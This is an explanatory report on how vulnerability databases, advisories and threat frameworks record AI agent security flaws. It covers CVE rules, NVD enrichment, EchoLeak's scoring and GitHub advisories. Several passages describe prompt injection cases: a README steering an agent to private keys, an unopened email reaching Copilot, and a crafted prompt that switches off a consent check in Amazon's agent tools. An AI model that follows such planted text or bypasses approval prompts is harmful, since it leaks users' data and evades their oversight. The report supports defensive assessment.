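# Sources of evidence on AI agent security: vulnerability databases, security advisories, vendor documents and industry frameworks

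## The kinds of source and the terms they use

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools such as a shell, a browser or a database. People use agents to write code, handle mail and operate other programs. Like other software, agents have security flaws, and the evidence about those flaws is spread across many sources. Public databases assign numbers and scores to vulnerabilities. Projects and vendors publish advisories and describe the risks of their own products. Victims and researchers write accounts of attacks, and industry groups list what could go wrong. Someone assessing an agent usually has to read several of these together, and words such as "vulnerability" and "incident" mean different things in different sources.

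Even one type of source on one product can produce a lot of reading. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) classifies 470 advisories filed in about eleven weeks from 31 January 2026 against OpenClaw, an open-source agent that takes its instructions through chat applications.

### An agent, a repository and five places for a flaw

In an ordinary program the code determines what happens, but in an agent the model's output is itself a control signal, as Suwansathit and colleagues put it. When the model emits a tool call, the surrounding software runs a command, reads a file or sends a message, so any text that reaches the model can influence what the computer does.

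Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol through which AI applications use tools and data that MCP servers offer. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced it in 2024 (Granados, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, 2026). The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), part of the specification, distinguishes hosts, clients and servers. The host is the AI application. It keeps the conversation and is responsible for enforcing security policy and obtaining the user's consent. The host contains clients, each of which connects to exactly one server. A server may run on the user's own machine or on the internet.

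Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to summarise a repository, which is a folder of source code together with its history. The agent connects to a small MCP server on the developer's machine, and the server offers tools for listing and reading files. The model asks for the README, the introductory text that most repositories contain. The host passes the request on, the server returns the text, and the host adds it to what the model reads before the model chooses its next action. Something can be wrong at five points:

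- The model may take a sentence in the README for an order.
- The agent software may run the next command without asking the developer, although its makers promise that it asks.
- The tool server may accept a file path that leads out of the repository, and hand over a private key.
- The configuration may be at fault while all the code is sound, for instance because somebody gave the server access to the whole home directory.
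- If the model or the server runs on a vendor's computers, the flaw may sit in that hosted service, which the developer can neither inspect nor update.

CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates vulnerability disclosure, makes the same point about information systems in general: vulnerabilities can arise as early as design and as late as deployment.

The OpenClaw advisories are spread very unevenly over places like these. Suwansathit and colleagues assign 121 of the 470 to the gateway, the component that authenticates connections and passes messages between the other parts. Only 11 concern the text that the model processes, and 2 concern the interface to the model's provider. For the provider interface and two other surfaces with hardly any advisories, they attribute the low counts to novelty rather than to an absence of risk. It seems at least as likely that the counts are low because an advisory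 normally describes something a maintainer can fix and names a version that contains the fix. A model's tendency to follow instructions in a README seldom has a fix of this kind.

Attackers exploit that readiness through prompt injection, in which a language model follows text from an untrusted source as if it were an instruction from its user or operator. Some specialists use narrower terms. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026), a paper from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry project under the standards body OASIS Open, uses "prompt injection" for attacks that arrive in a user's prompt. It uses "resource content poisoning" for hidden instructions in documents or databases that a server retrieves, and "tool poisoning" for tampering with the descriptions of a server's tools. The planted README is prompt injection under the broader definition, but resource content poisoning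 under the coalition's.

### Vulnerability, exploit, incident and threat

The definition of vulnerability that matters most in practice is in the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), because it governs which flaws receive a public identifier. It covers an instance of one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, as well as conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate an explicit or implicit security policy. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the US standards institute NIST, uses a wider definition, in which the weakness may also lie in security procedures or internal controls, and a person may trigger it by accident. By this definition, an office where everybody approves an agent's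 requests without reading them has a vulnerability, even if no product has one. There is no settled official wording, and NIST's own glossary lists eighteen definitions of *vulnerability*. One reads, in full, "The inability to withstand adversity", while several others differ from each other by only a word or two.

An exploit is a worked-out way of using a vulnerability. For most software it is a program or a crafted input, but for an agent it can be a paragraph of English. Nelson and colleagues, following US federal law, define an incident as an occurrence that actually or imminently jeopardises information or a system without lawful authority, or that violates or threatens to violate law, security policy or rules of acceptable use. A threat is any circumstance or event that could do harm through an information system, even if nothing has happened yet.

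The repository example illustrates all four terms. The file server's failure to check paths is a vulnerability. A README that gets the agent to fetch a file from outside the repository is an exploit. If an outsider plants that README in a public project and a developer's private key leaves the machine, that is an incident. The threat, present from the start, is that strangers can write text that an agent with access to private files will read.

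Often only some of the four are present. If a maintainer notices the missing check while reviewing the code and fixes it the same day, there was a vulnerability and a threat but no incident, and there may never be an exploit. An incident can also occur without a vulnerability under the CVE Program's rules. Suppose the developer deliberately switches off the agent's approval prompts, a change that the manual describes, and the README then causes the agent to delete a folder. That is an incident, but a CNA, one of the organisations that assign identifiers, should not treat a well-documented change by an authorised user as a vulnerability. If the product had shipped with approvals off, the CNA should normally have treated the insecure default as a vulnerability, unless the default was consistently documented and widely known. Whether the setting receives an identifier can therefore depend on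 who chose it, even if the damage is the same.

Malicious tool servers raise a similar difficulty. If a criminal writes a file server to steal keys, the rules forbid CNAs to call it a vulnerability, because the definition excludes general-purpose malicious code. If the criminal tampers with a legitimate server, a CNA may assign an identifier. Both attacks steal the same keys, but a search of vulnerability records might find only the second.

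The hardest case is when the server returns the README faithfully and the agent software works as documented, but the model still follows the planted instruction. The CVE Program gives CNAs little guidance here beyond a rule that they must not decide whether to assign an identifier solely on the basis that a product uses artificial intelligence. The CNA still has to judge whether the behaviour violates a security policy, which may be unwritten.

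The meaning of "incident" varies just as much. The AI Incident Database, a public collection maintained by the Responsible AI Collaborative, uses it for any alleged harm or near-harm involving an AI system, and uses "issue" for harm that is only anticipated (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, 2026). A self-driving car killing a pedestrian therefore counts as an incident, even without an attacker or a security breach. The stolen key would count both in this sense and in the security sense.

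### Identifiers, scores and lists

A CVE record is a public entry in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) system for one disclosed vulnerability, and each record has a unique identifier. People use "a CVE" to mean the identifier, the record and sometimes the flaw itself, and the CVE Program's *Terminology* marks the abbreviation alone as ambiguous. A CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) is an organisation authorised to assign these identifiers and publish the records within an agreed scope. Many CNAs are suppliers that write the records for their own products.

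Each record must name at least one product that the flaw affects or may affect, and give the flaw's type or cause. CNAs should take the type from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of the types of flaw that lead to vulnerabilities. The file server's missing check would go under CWE-22, path traversal.

Other bodies then add to the record. The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which NIST runs, lists all CVE records and adds data to some of them, a step known as enrichment, under a policy that NIST changed in 2026. The added data can include a Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) score, which rates severity from 0 to 10, and Common Platform Enumeration (CPE) identifiers, which are structured names for a vendor, product and version that let a scanner match a record to the software on a machine. A severity score does not measure how likely an attack is. The US cybersecurity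 agency CISA keeps the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog, which lists vulnerabilities that the agency knows attackers have exploited.

An advisory is a notice about a vulnerability, published by a maintainer, a vendor or a database. It usually lists the affected and repaired versions. GitHub, the site where most open-source projects keep their code, runs a database of advisories, and its staff have reviewed only some of them. A threat framework is a structured list of what could go wrong in a kind of system, built largely from expert judgement. Two examples are the Cloud Security Alliance's MAESTRO, which arranges threats to AI agents by layer, and the Coalition for Secure AI's paper, which lists twelve categories of threat to MCP deployments.

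### What each source rests on

Krawczyk and colleagues sort sources on AI security by whether they cover vulnerabilities, incidents or adversaries. This makes sources easier to find, but it groups together evidence of different strength. Their vulnerability group includes both a database with numbered entries and Google's Secure AI Framework, which they describe as primarily a playbook of best practices. Asking what a claim is based on is more helpful for deciding how much to believe it.

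| Basis of the claim | Typical sources | What such a source could establish about the repository |
|---|---|---|
| A confirmed flaw in a named version | CVE records, reviewed advisories, maintainers' own advisories | One version of the file server reads files outside the repository |
| A vendor's statement about its own product | Documentation, security pages, disclosure policies | The vendor says that its agent asks before running a command |
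| An account of an event | Incident reports, the AI Incident Database | An agent leaked a developer's key on a certain day |
| Expert judgement of what could happen | MAESTRO, the Coalition for Secure AI's paper | Text in a repository could steer an agent towards private files |

A single document can contain more than one of these. When a vendor publishes an advisory, anyone with the old version can test the claim that it contains the flaw. If the same advisory says that no customer was harmed, readers have only the vendor's word. A Coalition for Secure AI paper presents three cases as "significant security incidents across MCP deployments", but only the first is plainly an account of something that happened to users. In that case, a flaw in how the software company Asana separated its customers allowed data to cross between up to 1,000 organisations. The second case is a vulnerability in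 a WordPress plugin on more than 100,000 sites, for which the paper gives a patch date but describes no attack. In the third, researchers showed that text in a support ticket could lead a coding agent to expose private database tables.

### Four questions to put to a source

Suppliers often write the CVE records for their own products, because the CVE Program gives the CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) with the most appropriate scope the first opportunity to assign an identifier. Suppliers know their code best, but they also have a reputation to protect.

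A CVE record needs at least one public reference that supports its content, but that reference can be the CNA's own advisory. If a supplier determines that a vulnerability exists, other CNAs should agree. Anyone may dispute a record, so an error can come to light if someone objects. "Confirmed" in the table above may therefore mean only that the product's maker accepts the report.

What a source omits depends on its type as much as on its publisher's candour. CVE records can cover hosted services, and the rules provide a tag for products available only as hosted services. But a CNA's duty to disclose is strongest when a flaw could cause significant harm or requires action by outside parties, and a vendor that quickly fixes its own servers may conclude that neither condition applies. Incident collections also have gaps within their entries. Krawczyk and colleagues found that the basic fields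 of the AI Incident Database were reliably filled, but optional ones, such as type of harm or the attacker's intent, were filled inconsistently. A count by attacker's intent would therefore depend on which entries volunteers had annotated.

Sources on agent security can go out of date within weeks. In February 2026, the largest group of the 190 OpenClaw advisories, 24.2%, concerned the component that decides which commands the agent may run. By mid-April there were 470 advisories, and Suwansathit and colleagues ranked that component third, at 16.4%.

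Guidance can become outdated when the technology it covers changes. The Coalition for Secure AI's paper, which its governing board approved in January 2026, describes each connection between an MCP client and server as a dedicated, stateful session, and lists session management as one reason MCP needs its own threat model. On 28 July the maintainers announced on the Model Context Protocol blog (2026) that they had removed sessions from the protocol. They also deprecated Roots, a feature the paper lists among the controls for threats such as path traversal. Roots will keep working for at least another twelve months, and servers written for earlier versions remain in use, so an assessor needs to know which version a server runs before applying the paper's advice.

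## CVE records and the National Vulnerability Database

Several organisations write parts of a CVE record, and NIST may add more after copying it into the NVD. One example they all wrote about is EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that uses a user's mail and documents to answer questions. The research group Aim Labs found that an attacker could reach the model through an email that nobody opens. A social-media post on Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711* page describes how the email stays in the inbox until the user asks a routine question and Copilot retrieves it for the model to read.

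### From a report to an entry

According to Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, a disclosure usually starts when the finder reports the flaw to the vendor. The finder commonly allows a fixed period, often 90 days, for a fix before details become public. A CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), frequently the vendor itself, reserves an identifier when it accepts the report or confirms the flaw. It publishes the record later, usually with a fix and an advisory.

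A vendor that refuses to assign a CVE identifier is harder to overrule when the flaw is not public. Under the CVE Program's rules, if the flaw is already public and the responsible CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) declines or does not respond within 72 hours, a Root, which supervises a group of CNAs, must decide whether the flaw is a vulnerability. If it is, the Root must direct another CNA to assign the identifier. If the flaw is still private and the CNA sees no vulnerability, the finder has to open a dispute. When a supplier will not request an identifier or does not answer, the finder can apply to MITRE, which runs the program's secretariat and serves as a CNA of last resort.

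The finished CVE record must include the product, the type of flaw, a public reference and a prose description. A severity score is optional. The reference must exist by the time the record is published, and a CNA's advisory must not contradict the CNA's own record. Agreement between a vendor's advisory and the vendor's own CVE record is therefore not independent confirmation.

After publication, CISA adds its own assessments to the record through a project called Vulnrichment, and NIST copies the record into the NVD. The table shows these steps for EchoLeak. It draws on the change histories in OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) and CVEFeed's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), and on the raw data reproduced by GCVE (2025), a vulnerability lookup site.

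| Who wrote it | What they wrote | When |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, as CNA | Reserved the identifier | 9 April 2025 |
| Microsoft | Description, product, score of 9.3, weakness type CWE-77 | 11 June 2025 |
| CISA | No known exploitation; attackers can automate the attack; partial technical impact | 11 June 2025 |
| CISA | Changed the technical impact to total | 14 June 2025 |
| NIST | Score of 7.5 and a CPE name for the product | 10 July 2025 |
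| CVE Program | Link to Aim Labs' account | 4 August 2025 |
| Microsoft | Replaced CWE-77 with CWE-74 | 20 February 2026 |

Microsoft reserved the identifier 63 days before it published the record. Mosk treats this gap as a lower bound on the time between a flaw's discovery and disclosure.

The CVE record for EchoLeak, one of the best-known examples of prompt injection, describes the flaw in a single sentence. It calls the flaw "Ai command injection" and says an unauthorised attacker can disclose information over a network. The description doesn't mention email or use the words "prompt injection", so a text search for that phrase misses it. The name EchoLeak appears only in a web address that the CVE Program added to the record eight weeks later.

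The weakness type is no better as a search term. CWE-77 covers command injection and CWE-74 covers injection more broadly, although the catalogue also has a type for prompt injection. A study that counted weakness types in January 2026 would have classified EchoLeak differently from one that counted in March. Copies of the record can also be out of date. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a page from the Spanish cybersecurity institute, lists CWE-77 and was last modified in August 2025.

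Copies can also introduce errors. Under "Remediation", OpenCVE's page has a standard line that the vendor currently provides no fix or workaround. But in its part of the record, Microsoft labels its advisory a patch and includes a code for an official fix in the longer form of its score. An assessor who relied on OpenCVE's line could report an open flaw in a service that Microsoft has repaired.

### Why Microsoft and NIST scored EchoLeak differently

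Microsoft's 9.3 falls in the "critical" band, which starts at 9.0, while NIST's 7.5 is "high". Both used version 3.1 of CVSS, which calculates a score from eight multiple-choice answers, and they disagreed on two. Microsoft judged that the attack had a low impact on integrity, meaning that an attacker could alter some data, while NIST saw no such impact. Microsoft also judged that the attack changes "scope", meaning that exploiting the vulnerable component harms something under a different security authority, but NIST disagreed.

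The formula shows how much each answer contributes. It starts with exploitability, and the two agree on this part. Both describe a low-complexity attack over the network that requires no account and no action by the victim.

8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.9

Impact depends on the loss of confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A), each rated high (0.56), low (0.22) or none (0). The formula combines them as 1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A), which gives 0.56 for NIST's ratings and 1 − 0.44 × 0.78 ≈ 0.657 for Microsoft's. NIST rated the scope as unchanged, so the formula multiplies 0.56 by 6.42 to get an impact of 3.6, then adds exploitability and rounds up to 7.5. Microsoft rated the scope as changed, so the formula subtracts 0.029 from 0.657, multiplies the result by 7.52 and subtracts a correction that is negligible here, giving an impact of 4.7. It then adds exploitability, multiplies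 the sum by 1.08 and rounds up to 9.3.

NIST's score would have been 8.2 if it had accepted only the low integrity impact and 8.6 if it had accepted only the change of scope, so neither change alone would have raised the rating to critical.

Neither organisation's entry explains its answers. Scope is hard to judge for an assistant like Copilot, which is designed to retrieve data from other stores. A scorer will see a change of scope only if they regard the mailbox as a separate system rather than as part of Copilot. The same doubt arises for almost any agent whose tools have their own permissions, so disagreements of this kind should be common in agent records, although one flaw is not enough to show how common.

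Readers often see only one of the two numbers. Intruder's page shows the 7.5 and INCIBE's shows the 9.3, so an organisation that acts only on critical flaws would act on EchoLeak only if it used INCIBE's figure. A score is usable as evidence only when it comes with the scorer's name and the full set of answers.

### When an AI flaw qualifies for an identifier

The CVE Program's rules have no chapter on AI, but several general rules cover most cases. Under one of them, CVE Numbering Authorities should not treat a bypass of an inherently imperfect detection or mitigation technique as a vulnerability, unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. The program clarified this rule in August 2026. A filter for malicious prompts is an inherently imperfect technique, so a new phrasing that gets past it should not normally receive a CVE identifier.

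Another rule covers products that are vulnerable because they use another product's specification, and it is relevant to MCP servers because they all use the MCP specification. If the specification can be used securely, each vulnerable implementation must get its own identifier; otherwise, a single identifier must cover them all. The CVE list can therefore gain one record or dozens, depending on whether a problem is judged to lie in MCP or in the servers built on it.

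CNAs that cannot reach a clear decision after a good-faith effort should assign an identifier, so that people can at least discuss the issue under a common name. This rule favours assigning identifiers in borderline AI cases, such as an agent that follows instructions in a README, but only if the CNA admits it is undecided.

The CVE program has been slow to give more specific guidance. Its AI working group formed in August 2024, according to Keller in *No CVE, no problem?*, a blog post from the security company Zafran. The group concluded early on, Keller reports, that prompt injections generally do not qualify for a CVE record if they only bypass detection, but can if they produce a classic security weakness, such as exposed personal data. EchoLeak clearly belongs to the second kind. In October 2025 the group presented a draft playbook to the CVE Board (2025), which oversees the program.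 The draft covers prompt injection and flaws in how model files are loaded, and the group stressed that most issues arise in applications of models rather than in the models themselves. The Board was still discussing whether to publish the playbook as a white paper or a blog post, and asked for a sharper distinction between vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploits.

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* defends the same division at greater length. It proposes asking whether a model has failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and whether the problem is specific to that model, so that an identifier would help its users fix something. NVIDIA argues that jailbreaks, extraction of training data and theft of model weights almost always fail these tests, because any model that accepts unrestricted queries is open to them. It compares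 them to SQL injection, where an attacker enters database commands through a web form. The database works as designed, and the fault lies with the application that failed to clean the input. NVIDIA makes one exception, for a model that somebody has deliberately poisoned during training, because the resulting weight file is a distinct object that people can track.

The analogy works less well for agents than for databases. A web developer can reliably separate data from commands in an SQL query, and is at fault if the application doesn't do so. A developer who passes a README to a language model has no equally reliable way to mark it as data. NVIDIA's advice to fix the surrounding application still makes sense, because the application can withhold tools or require approval. But this approach produces records of missing safeguards and no record of the model's susceptibility, which is the reason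 the safeguards are needed.

CVE-2026-78379, published in August 2026 and included in GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* listing, is an example of an agent flaw that easily qualifies for a CVE record. It concerns Amazon Strands Agents Tools, a package of tools for agents. One tool runs Python code after asking a human for consent. A crafted prompt could make the agent call this tool through a second one, which runs other tools in batches, and pass along a setting that turned off the consent request. The record uses the catalogue's wording for prompt injection, but users fix the flaw with an ordinary update to version 0.8.5. Since the flaw has a range of affected versions and a fix, a CNA can describe it without a theory of language models.

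Microsoft has fixed EchoLeak, but its CVE record gives no range of affected versions because Copilot is a hosted service. The record has a dash in place of the affected version and carries the tag "exclusively-hosted-service", which is required when every affected product is only available as a hosted service. The CNA must omit the tag if the flaw also affects software that customers run themselves, so a search for the tag does not find every flaw in a hosted agent. The tag also does not indicate whether customers need to do anything. The CVE Board has separately proposed a conference panel on cloud vulnerabilities and "no-action CVEs".

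Keller notes that researchers recently reported seven findings on ChatGPT, some of which could expose personal data, and that findings of this kind typically receive no CVE identifier. Microsoft, however, assigned one to EchoLeak. The difference may reflect vendors' habits as much as the flaws themselves.

### NIST's change of April 2026

Until spring 2026, NIST aimed to analyse every CVE record. On 15 April, NIST (2026) announced that it would give priority to three groups:

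- flaws in CISA's KEV catalog
- flaws in software that US federal agencies use
- flaws in critical software, a category that goes back to a US executive order of 2021, Executive Order 14028.

The NVD still lists all other records, but labels them "lowest priority" and does not schedule them for immediate enrichment. NIST concedes that these flaws may seriously harm affected systems, but argues that they generally pose less systemic risk. Anyone can request enrichment by email, and NIST will schedule it as resources allow.

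NIST also stopped routinely adding its own severity score where the CNA has supplied one, though users can request a separate score. If Microsoft had published EchoLeak a year later, the NVD would probably show only Microsoft's score of 9.3, and readers would not see that NIST might have answered two of the scoring questions differently. Disagreements between scores will appear less often in the data, even if analysts disagree as often as before.

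The NVD had built up a backlog since early 2024, and NIST moved every unenriched entry with an NVD publication date before 1 March 2026 into a category called "Not Scheduled". The backlog never included KEV entries. The backlog period covers about the first fifteen months of MCP and the first weeks of the OpenClaw advisories, so records of early flaws in agent software that NIST had not reached by then may remain unenriched. If a record changes after enrichment, NIST now reanalyses it only when it knows that the change materially affects the data it added.

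The reason for all this is the volume of submissions, which rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025. In the first quarter of 2026, submissions were nearly a third higher than a year earlier. NIST enriched nearly 42,000 CVEs in 2025, 45% more than in any previous year, but 48,171 appeared that year, according to Jerry Gamblin, a security engineer quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). Gamblin forecast 70,135 for 2026.

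That forecast already looks far too low. Mosk's dataset contains 177,104 vulnerabilities from January 2024 to October 2026, all but 720 of them with a CVE identifier. About 103,900 date from before April 2026. The other 73,200 or so date from April to October, and they already exceed the number Gamblin expected for the full year. The monthly average rose from roughly 3,800 before April to 10,500 from April on. At its record 2025 pace, NIST could enrich about a third of the new vulnerabilities.

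### What a search for agent software now misses

Microsoft 365 Copilot could qualify for enrichment because federal agencies use Microsoft's office software. An agent that is built into a browser or an operating system, or that runs with elevated privileges, has a fair chance of counting as critical software. The small MCP file server from the README example probably meets neither condition. Its path traversal flaw would then qualify only by entering the KEV catalog, which happens only after attackers have exploited the flaw and CISA has learned of the attack.

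Few flaws enter the KEV catalog. Mosk combines it with a larger catalog from the security firm VulnCheck, and together the two list 5,718 CVEs as exploited. According to OpenCVE, EchoLeak is not in the KEV catalog. In May 2025, CISA did add a flaw in software for building agents, CVE-2025-3248, which affects the open-source tool Langflow. It let attackers run code on a server without logging in or using prompt injection.

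Suppose the file server's maintainer gets a CVE record with a description, the type CWE-22 and a link to the repository, but no score or CPE name. The record meets every requirement of the CVE Program. But an NVD search for flaws scored 7 or higher does not return it, and a scanner that matches software by CPE name does not link it to the copy of the server on a developer's laptop. A search of descriptions for the server's name still finds it. GitHub imports NVD entries into its own advisory database, so the same gap can appear there.

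Product names were already a problem before April. At a forum of the CVE Program (2026) in July, Aubrey Olandt of the software company Red Hat said that inconsistent naming and incomplete identifiers make it hard to trace a flaw in a component to the products that contain it. Agents often consist of many such components. Another speaker, Saeed Abbasi of the security company Qualys, pointed out that single records poorly represent attacks that chain several weaknesses. An attack through the README could combine an injected instruction, a missing approval step and a path traversal. An assessor who found a record only for the traversal, with a moderate score, could underestimate the severity of the whole attack.

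For agent software, an empty result from a search by score or CPE name is weak evidence that no CVE records exist. Searching the CVE list by repository name and by words in the description takes longer but does not depend on NVD enrichment. A missing score should count as unknown severity, not low severity.

CISA's Vulnrichment fills part of the gap. For EchoLeak, it answered three questions from a method called Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization: whether exploitation is known, whether attackers can automate the attack, and how much control they gain. These answers help people decide what to fix first, but they don't include a second severity score. They came within half an hour of publication, a month before NIST's score. The answer about control, called technical impact, changed from partial to total after three days, which suggests that the earliest answers should be treated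 as provisional.

Suppliers may provide more of the information in CVE records. *CVE Announce* (2026), the CVE Program's newsletter, describes a pilot from April to July 2026 that let suppliers add their own content to the records. More detail from suppliers would help with product names, but it would not replace an outside opinion on severity.

The European Union's vulnerability database gives EchoLeak another identifier, EUVD-2025-18114, but no further evidence. Its entry repeats Microsoft's sentence from the CVE record word for word, as OpenCVE's page shows. Anyone who merges databases has to match such identifiers first, or they will count the same flaw two or three times.

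This copying also makes the other databases depend on the CVE Program's survival. In April 2025 the US government's contract with MITRE to run the program came within a day of expiring before CISA extended it. Cybersecurity Dive's *CVE Program eyes automation and globalization to weather AI ‘vulnpocalypse’* (2026) reported in August 2026 that the program was still recovering from that crisis. More than 530 CNAs now write records, so much of the work would continue if the program lost its funding. But the common numbering and the rules against duplicates need a central coordinator, and without them a flaw in one MCP server could again have a different name in every database.

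### Why counts follow search effort

A product's number of CVE records depends on how many flaws it has, how hard people look for them and whether they publish what they find, so comparing products by this number can be misleading. Mosk's study of Project Glasswing separates these factors better than most studies. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a group of large US companies, including Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon Web Services, early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. Mosk's main comparison group is Chinese companies, which could not get access.

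Companies with access more than doubled their disclosures relative to the Chinese firms, an increase of about 36 vulnerabilities per firm per month. Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose to about two and a half times their previous level. Most of the flaws already existed, and the companies had acquired a better way to find them, so the increase does not mean that Microsoft's or Apple's products became twice as dangerous that spring.

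Attackers' behavior supports this reading. The share of the companies' vulnerabilities that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4% before the launch. The number of exploited vulnerabilities did not change in a comparison with large firms outside China. The risk per record fell because the number of records grew, so a product's counts from before and after April 2026 do not measure the same thing.

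Independent researchers also responded to the project. After it began, those who had previously searched only the selected companies' code found 57% fewer flaws in it, and their reports on other vendors' products rose to roughly 2.5 times the earlier number. The number of flaws reported in a small vendor's products can therefore rise because a large vendor bought a better tool.

Mosk acknowledges that Anthropic chose the study's participants, that Chinese firms disclose under different laws, and that nobody can observe undiscovered flaws. These weaknesses make the exact size of the effect uncertain. They barely weaken the narrower claim that access to a search tool can double the number of disclosures within months, especially since disclosures began to rise in March, when participants were already using the model.

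AI companies may also do more searching for flaws. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* describes a six-month trial in which these companies can assign identifiers to flaws they find in other people's products. A human must validate each finding. The company may not assign an identifier if the supplier is itself a CNA, and must otherwise give the supplier 72 hours to choose another CNA. It also may not assign one if the flaw matters only in an unsupported or unrealistic installation. This last condition is stricter than the general rule, under which an undecided CNA should assign an identifier. Whether a borderline flaw in an agent gets a record could therefore depend on who found it.

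AI systems most easily find memory-safety flaws, such as writing beyond the end of a buffer, because the program crashes and the crash confirms the finding. Mosk contrasts these with missing authorisation checks and broken authentication, which no automatic test can confirm because someone has to understand how the software should behave. The consent bypass in Amazon's agent tools is closer to the second group. If automated search keeps favouring flaws that cause crashes, the CVE list could grow very quickly while the flaws most typical of agents make up a shrinking share of it.

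## GitHub Security Advisories

Each entry in GitHub's Advisory Database is a GitHub Security Advisory (GHSA). Reviewed entries give the package name and version numbers that developers use when they install the software. This makes the database more useful than a search by CPE name for software such as a small MCP file server. A scanner that searches by CPE name can miss a path traversal flaw in that server even when the flaw has a complete CVE record.

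### Two routes into the database

One route starts with a project's maintainers. Suppose a researcher privately tells the file server's maintainer about the missing path check. GitHub's *Repository security advisories* explains that the maintainer can open a draft advisory in the project's repository, discuss the flaw there with the researcher, and prepare a fix in a temporary private copy of the code. Once the maintainer publishes the draft, anyone can read it as a repository advisory. It stays in the project's repository, and GitHub's curators decide whether to also add it to the global database.

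The other main source of entries is the NVD. If somebody obtains a CVE record for a flaw without using GitHub, the NVD lists it and GitHub copies the entry automatically. GitHub's *Advisory Database now includes an unreviewed advisories section* (2021) announced this import. Until then, the database contained only entries that GitHub's staff had approved. GitHub added the NVD's historical entries in June 2022. Fewer entries come from databases for particular programming languages, such as Rust and Python.

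*Characterizing and Modeling the GitHub Security Advisories Review Pipeline* (Segal, Segal and colleagues, 2026) reports 288,604 advisories up to August 2025. GitHub had reviewed 23,563 of them, about 8%. Of those reviewed, 67% came from the NVD and 26% from repository advisories.

### What a review adds

A curator identifies the affected package, checks the affected and fixed versions against the release history, looks for duplicates, and checks the weakness type and severity score. This can take a few minutes or much longer. GitHub's *Inside the Advisory Database and what happens when vulnerability volume breaks records* (2026) gives the example of an advisory about "foo", which might mean a JavaScript package, a Python package or an unrelated Java one. Sometimes the CVE record, the maintainer's advisory and the code history differ on what is affected, and the curator must decide which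 is right.

GitHub's Dependabot service alerts the owners of repositories that depend on a vulnerable package, but only if GitHub has reviewed the advisory. If the file server's flaw has only an unreviewed advisory, Dependabot won't alert the owners of projects that include the server.

An advisory can be unreviewed because curators haven't reached it yet, because it doesn't describe a valid vulnerability, or because it concerns software outside the twelve package ecosystems that GitHub supports. Perl is not one of those ecosystems, so entries for a Perl module in GitHub's May 2026 listing were labeled "unreviewed". According to GitHub's *A year of open source vulnerability trends*, curators have already looked at most unreviewed entries and found that they affect no supported package.

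Most unreviewed advisories are not waiting for review, which undermines an estimate that GitHub would need about 95 years to clear them. Gooding (2026), in *OpenClaw Advisory Surge Highlights Gaps Between GHSA and CVE Tracking*, an article for the security company Socket, attributes the estimate to researchers at UC Irvine. They found more than 213,000 unreviewed advisories in April 2024 and based their calculation on a rate of fewer than six reviews a day. The "unreviewed" label is still a nuisance for assessors because it doesn't distinguish advisories that a curator has set aside from those that nobody has opened.

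### Advisories without a CVE identifier

Every advisory gets a GHSA identifier automatically. A CVE identifier requires a separate request, which GitHub's *Publishing a repository security advisory* marks as optional. GitHub is a CNA and usually answers requests within 72 hours, but it cannot assign CVE identifiers for projects that another CNA covers. A maintainer who skips the request can still publish the advisory, and if the package is in a supported ecosystem, the advisory can pass review and trigger alerts.

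In early 2026, OpenClaw's maintainers published more than 200 advisories in about three weeks, and 170 of them had no CVE identifier. VulnCheck, a security firm and CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), wanted to assign identifiers and asked two maintainers. Gooding reports that one didn't respond and the other wrote, "GHSA's are fine at this stage, thanks." VulnCheck then tried to claim all 170 through an informal procedure in which CNAs announce that they intend to evaluate a flaw. MITRE objected that the procedure applies to individual vulnerabilities, not to a whole supplier.

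VulnCheck issued CVE records for some OpenClaw flaws. GCVE (2026) reproduces one, CVE-2026-28452, in which VulnCheck cites the project's own advisory as the vendor's statement. Such a record lets tools that search by CVE identifier find the flaw, but citing the project's advisory does not independently support the claim that the flaw exists.

Practitioners disagree about how much a missing CVE identifier matters. Alexandre Dulaunoy, who heads security research at CIRCL, asked why anyone needs one when a documented advisory is already public. Josh Bressers of the security company Anchore agreed that relying on several kinds of identifier may be the future, but said that many organisations still disregard anything that isn't a CVE. Bressers' point matters more for an assessor today, because most of the scanners and compliance tools that companies use rely on CVE identifiers. If a project's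 maintainers prefer GHSAs, a clean result from one of these tools is weak evidence that the project has no known vulnerabilities.

GitHub shows a score from the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) only for advisories with a CVE identifier. EPSS is a model that estimates the probability that a vulnerability will be exploited within 30 days.

Any maintainer on GitHub can request a CVE identifier, even for software outside the supported ecosystems. Flaws in such software can have CVE records but don't qualify for a reviewed advisory. In 2025, they accounted for 1,480 of the 2,903 CVE records that GitHub published as a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA).

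### How OSV reuses the data

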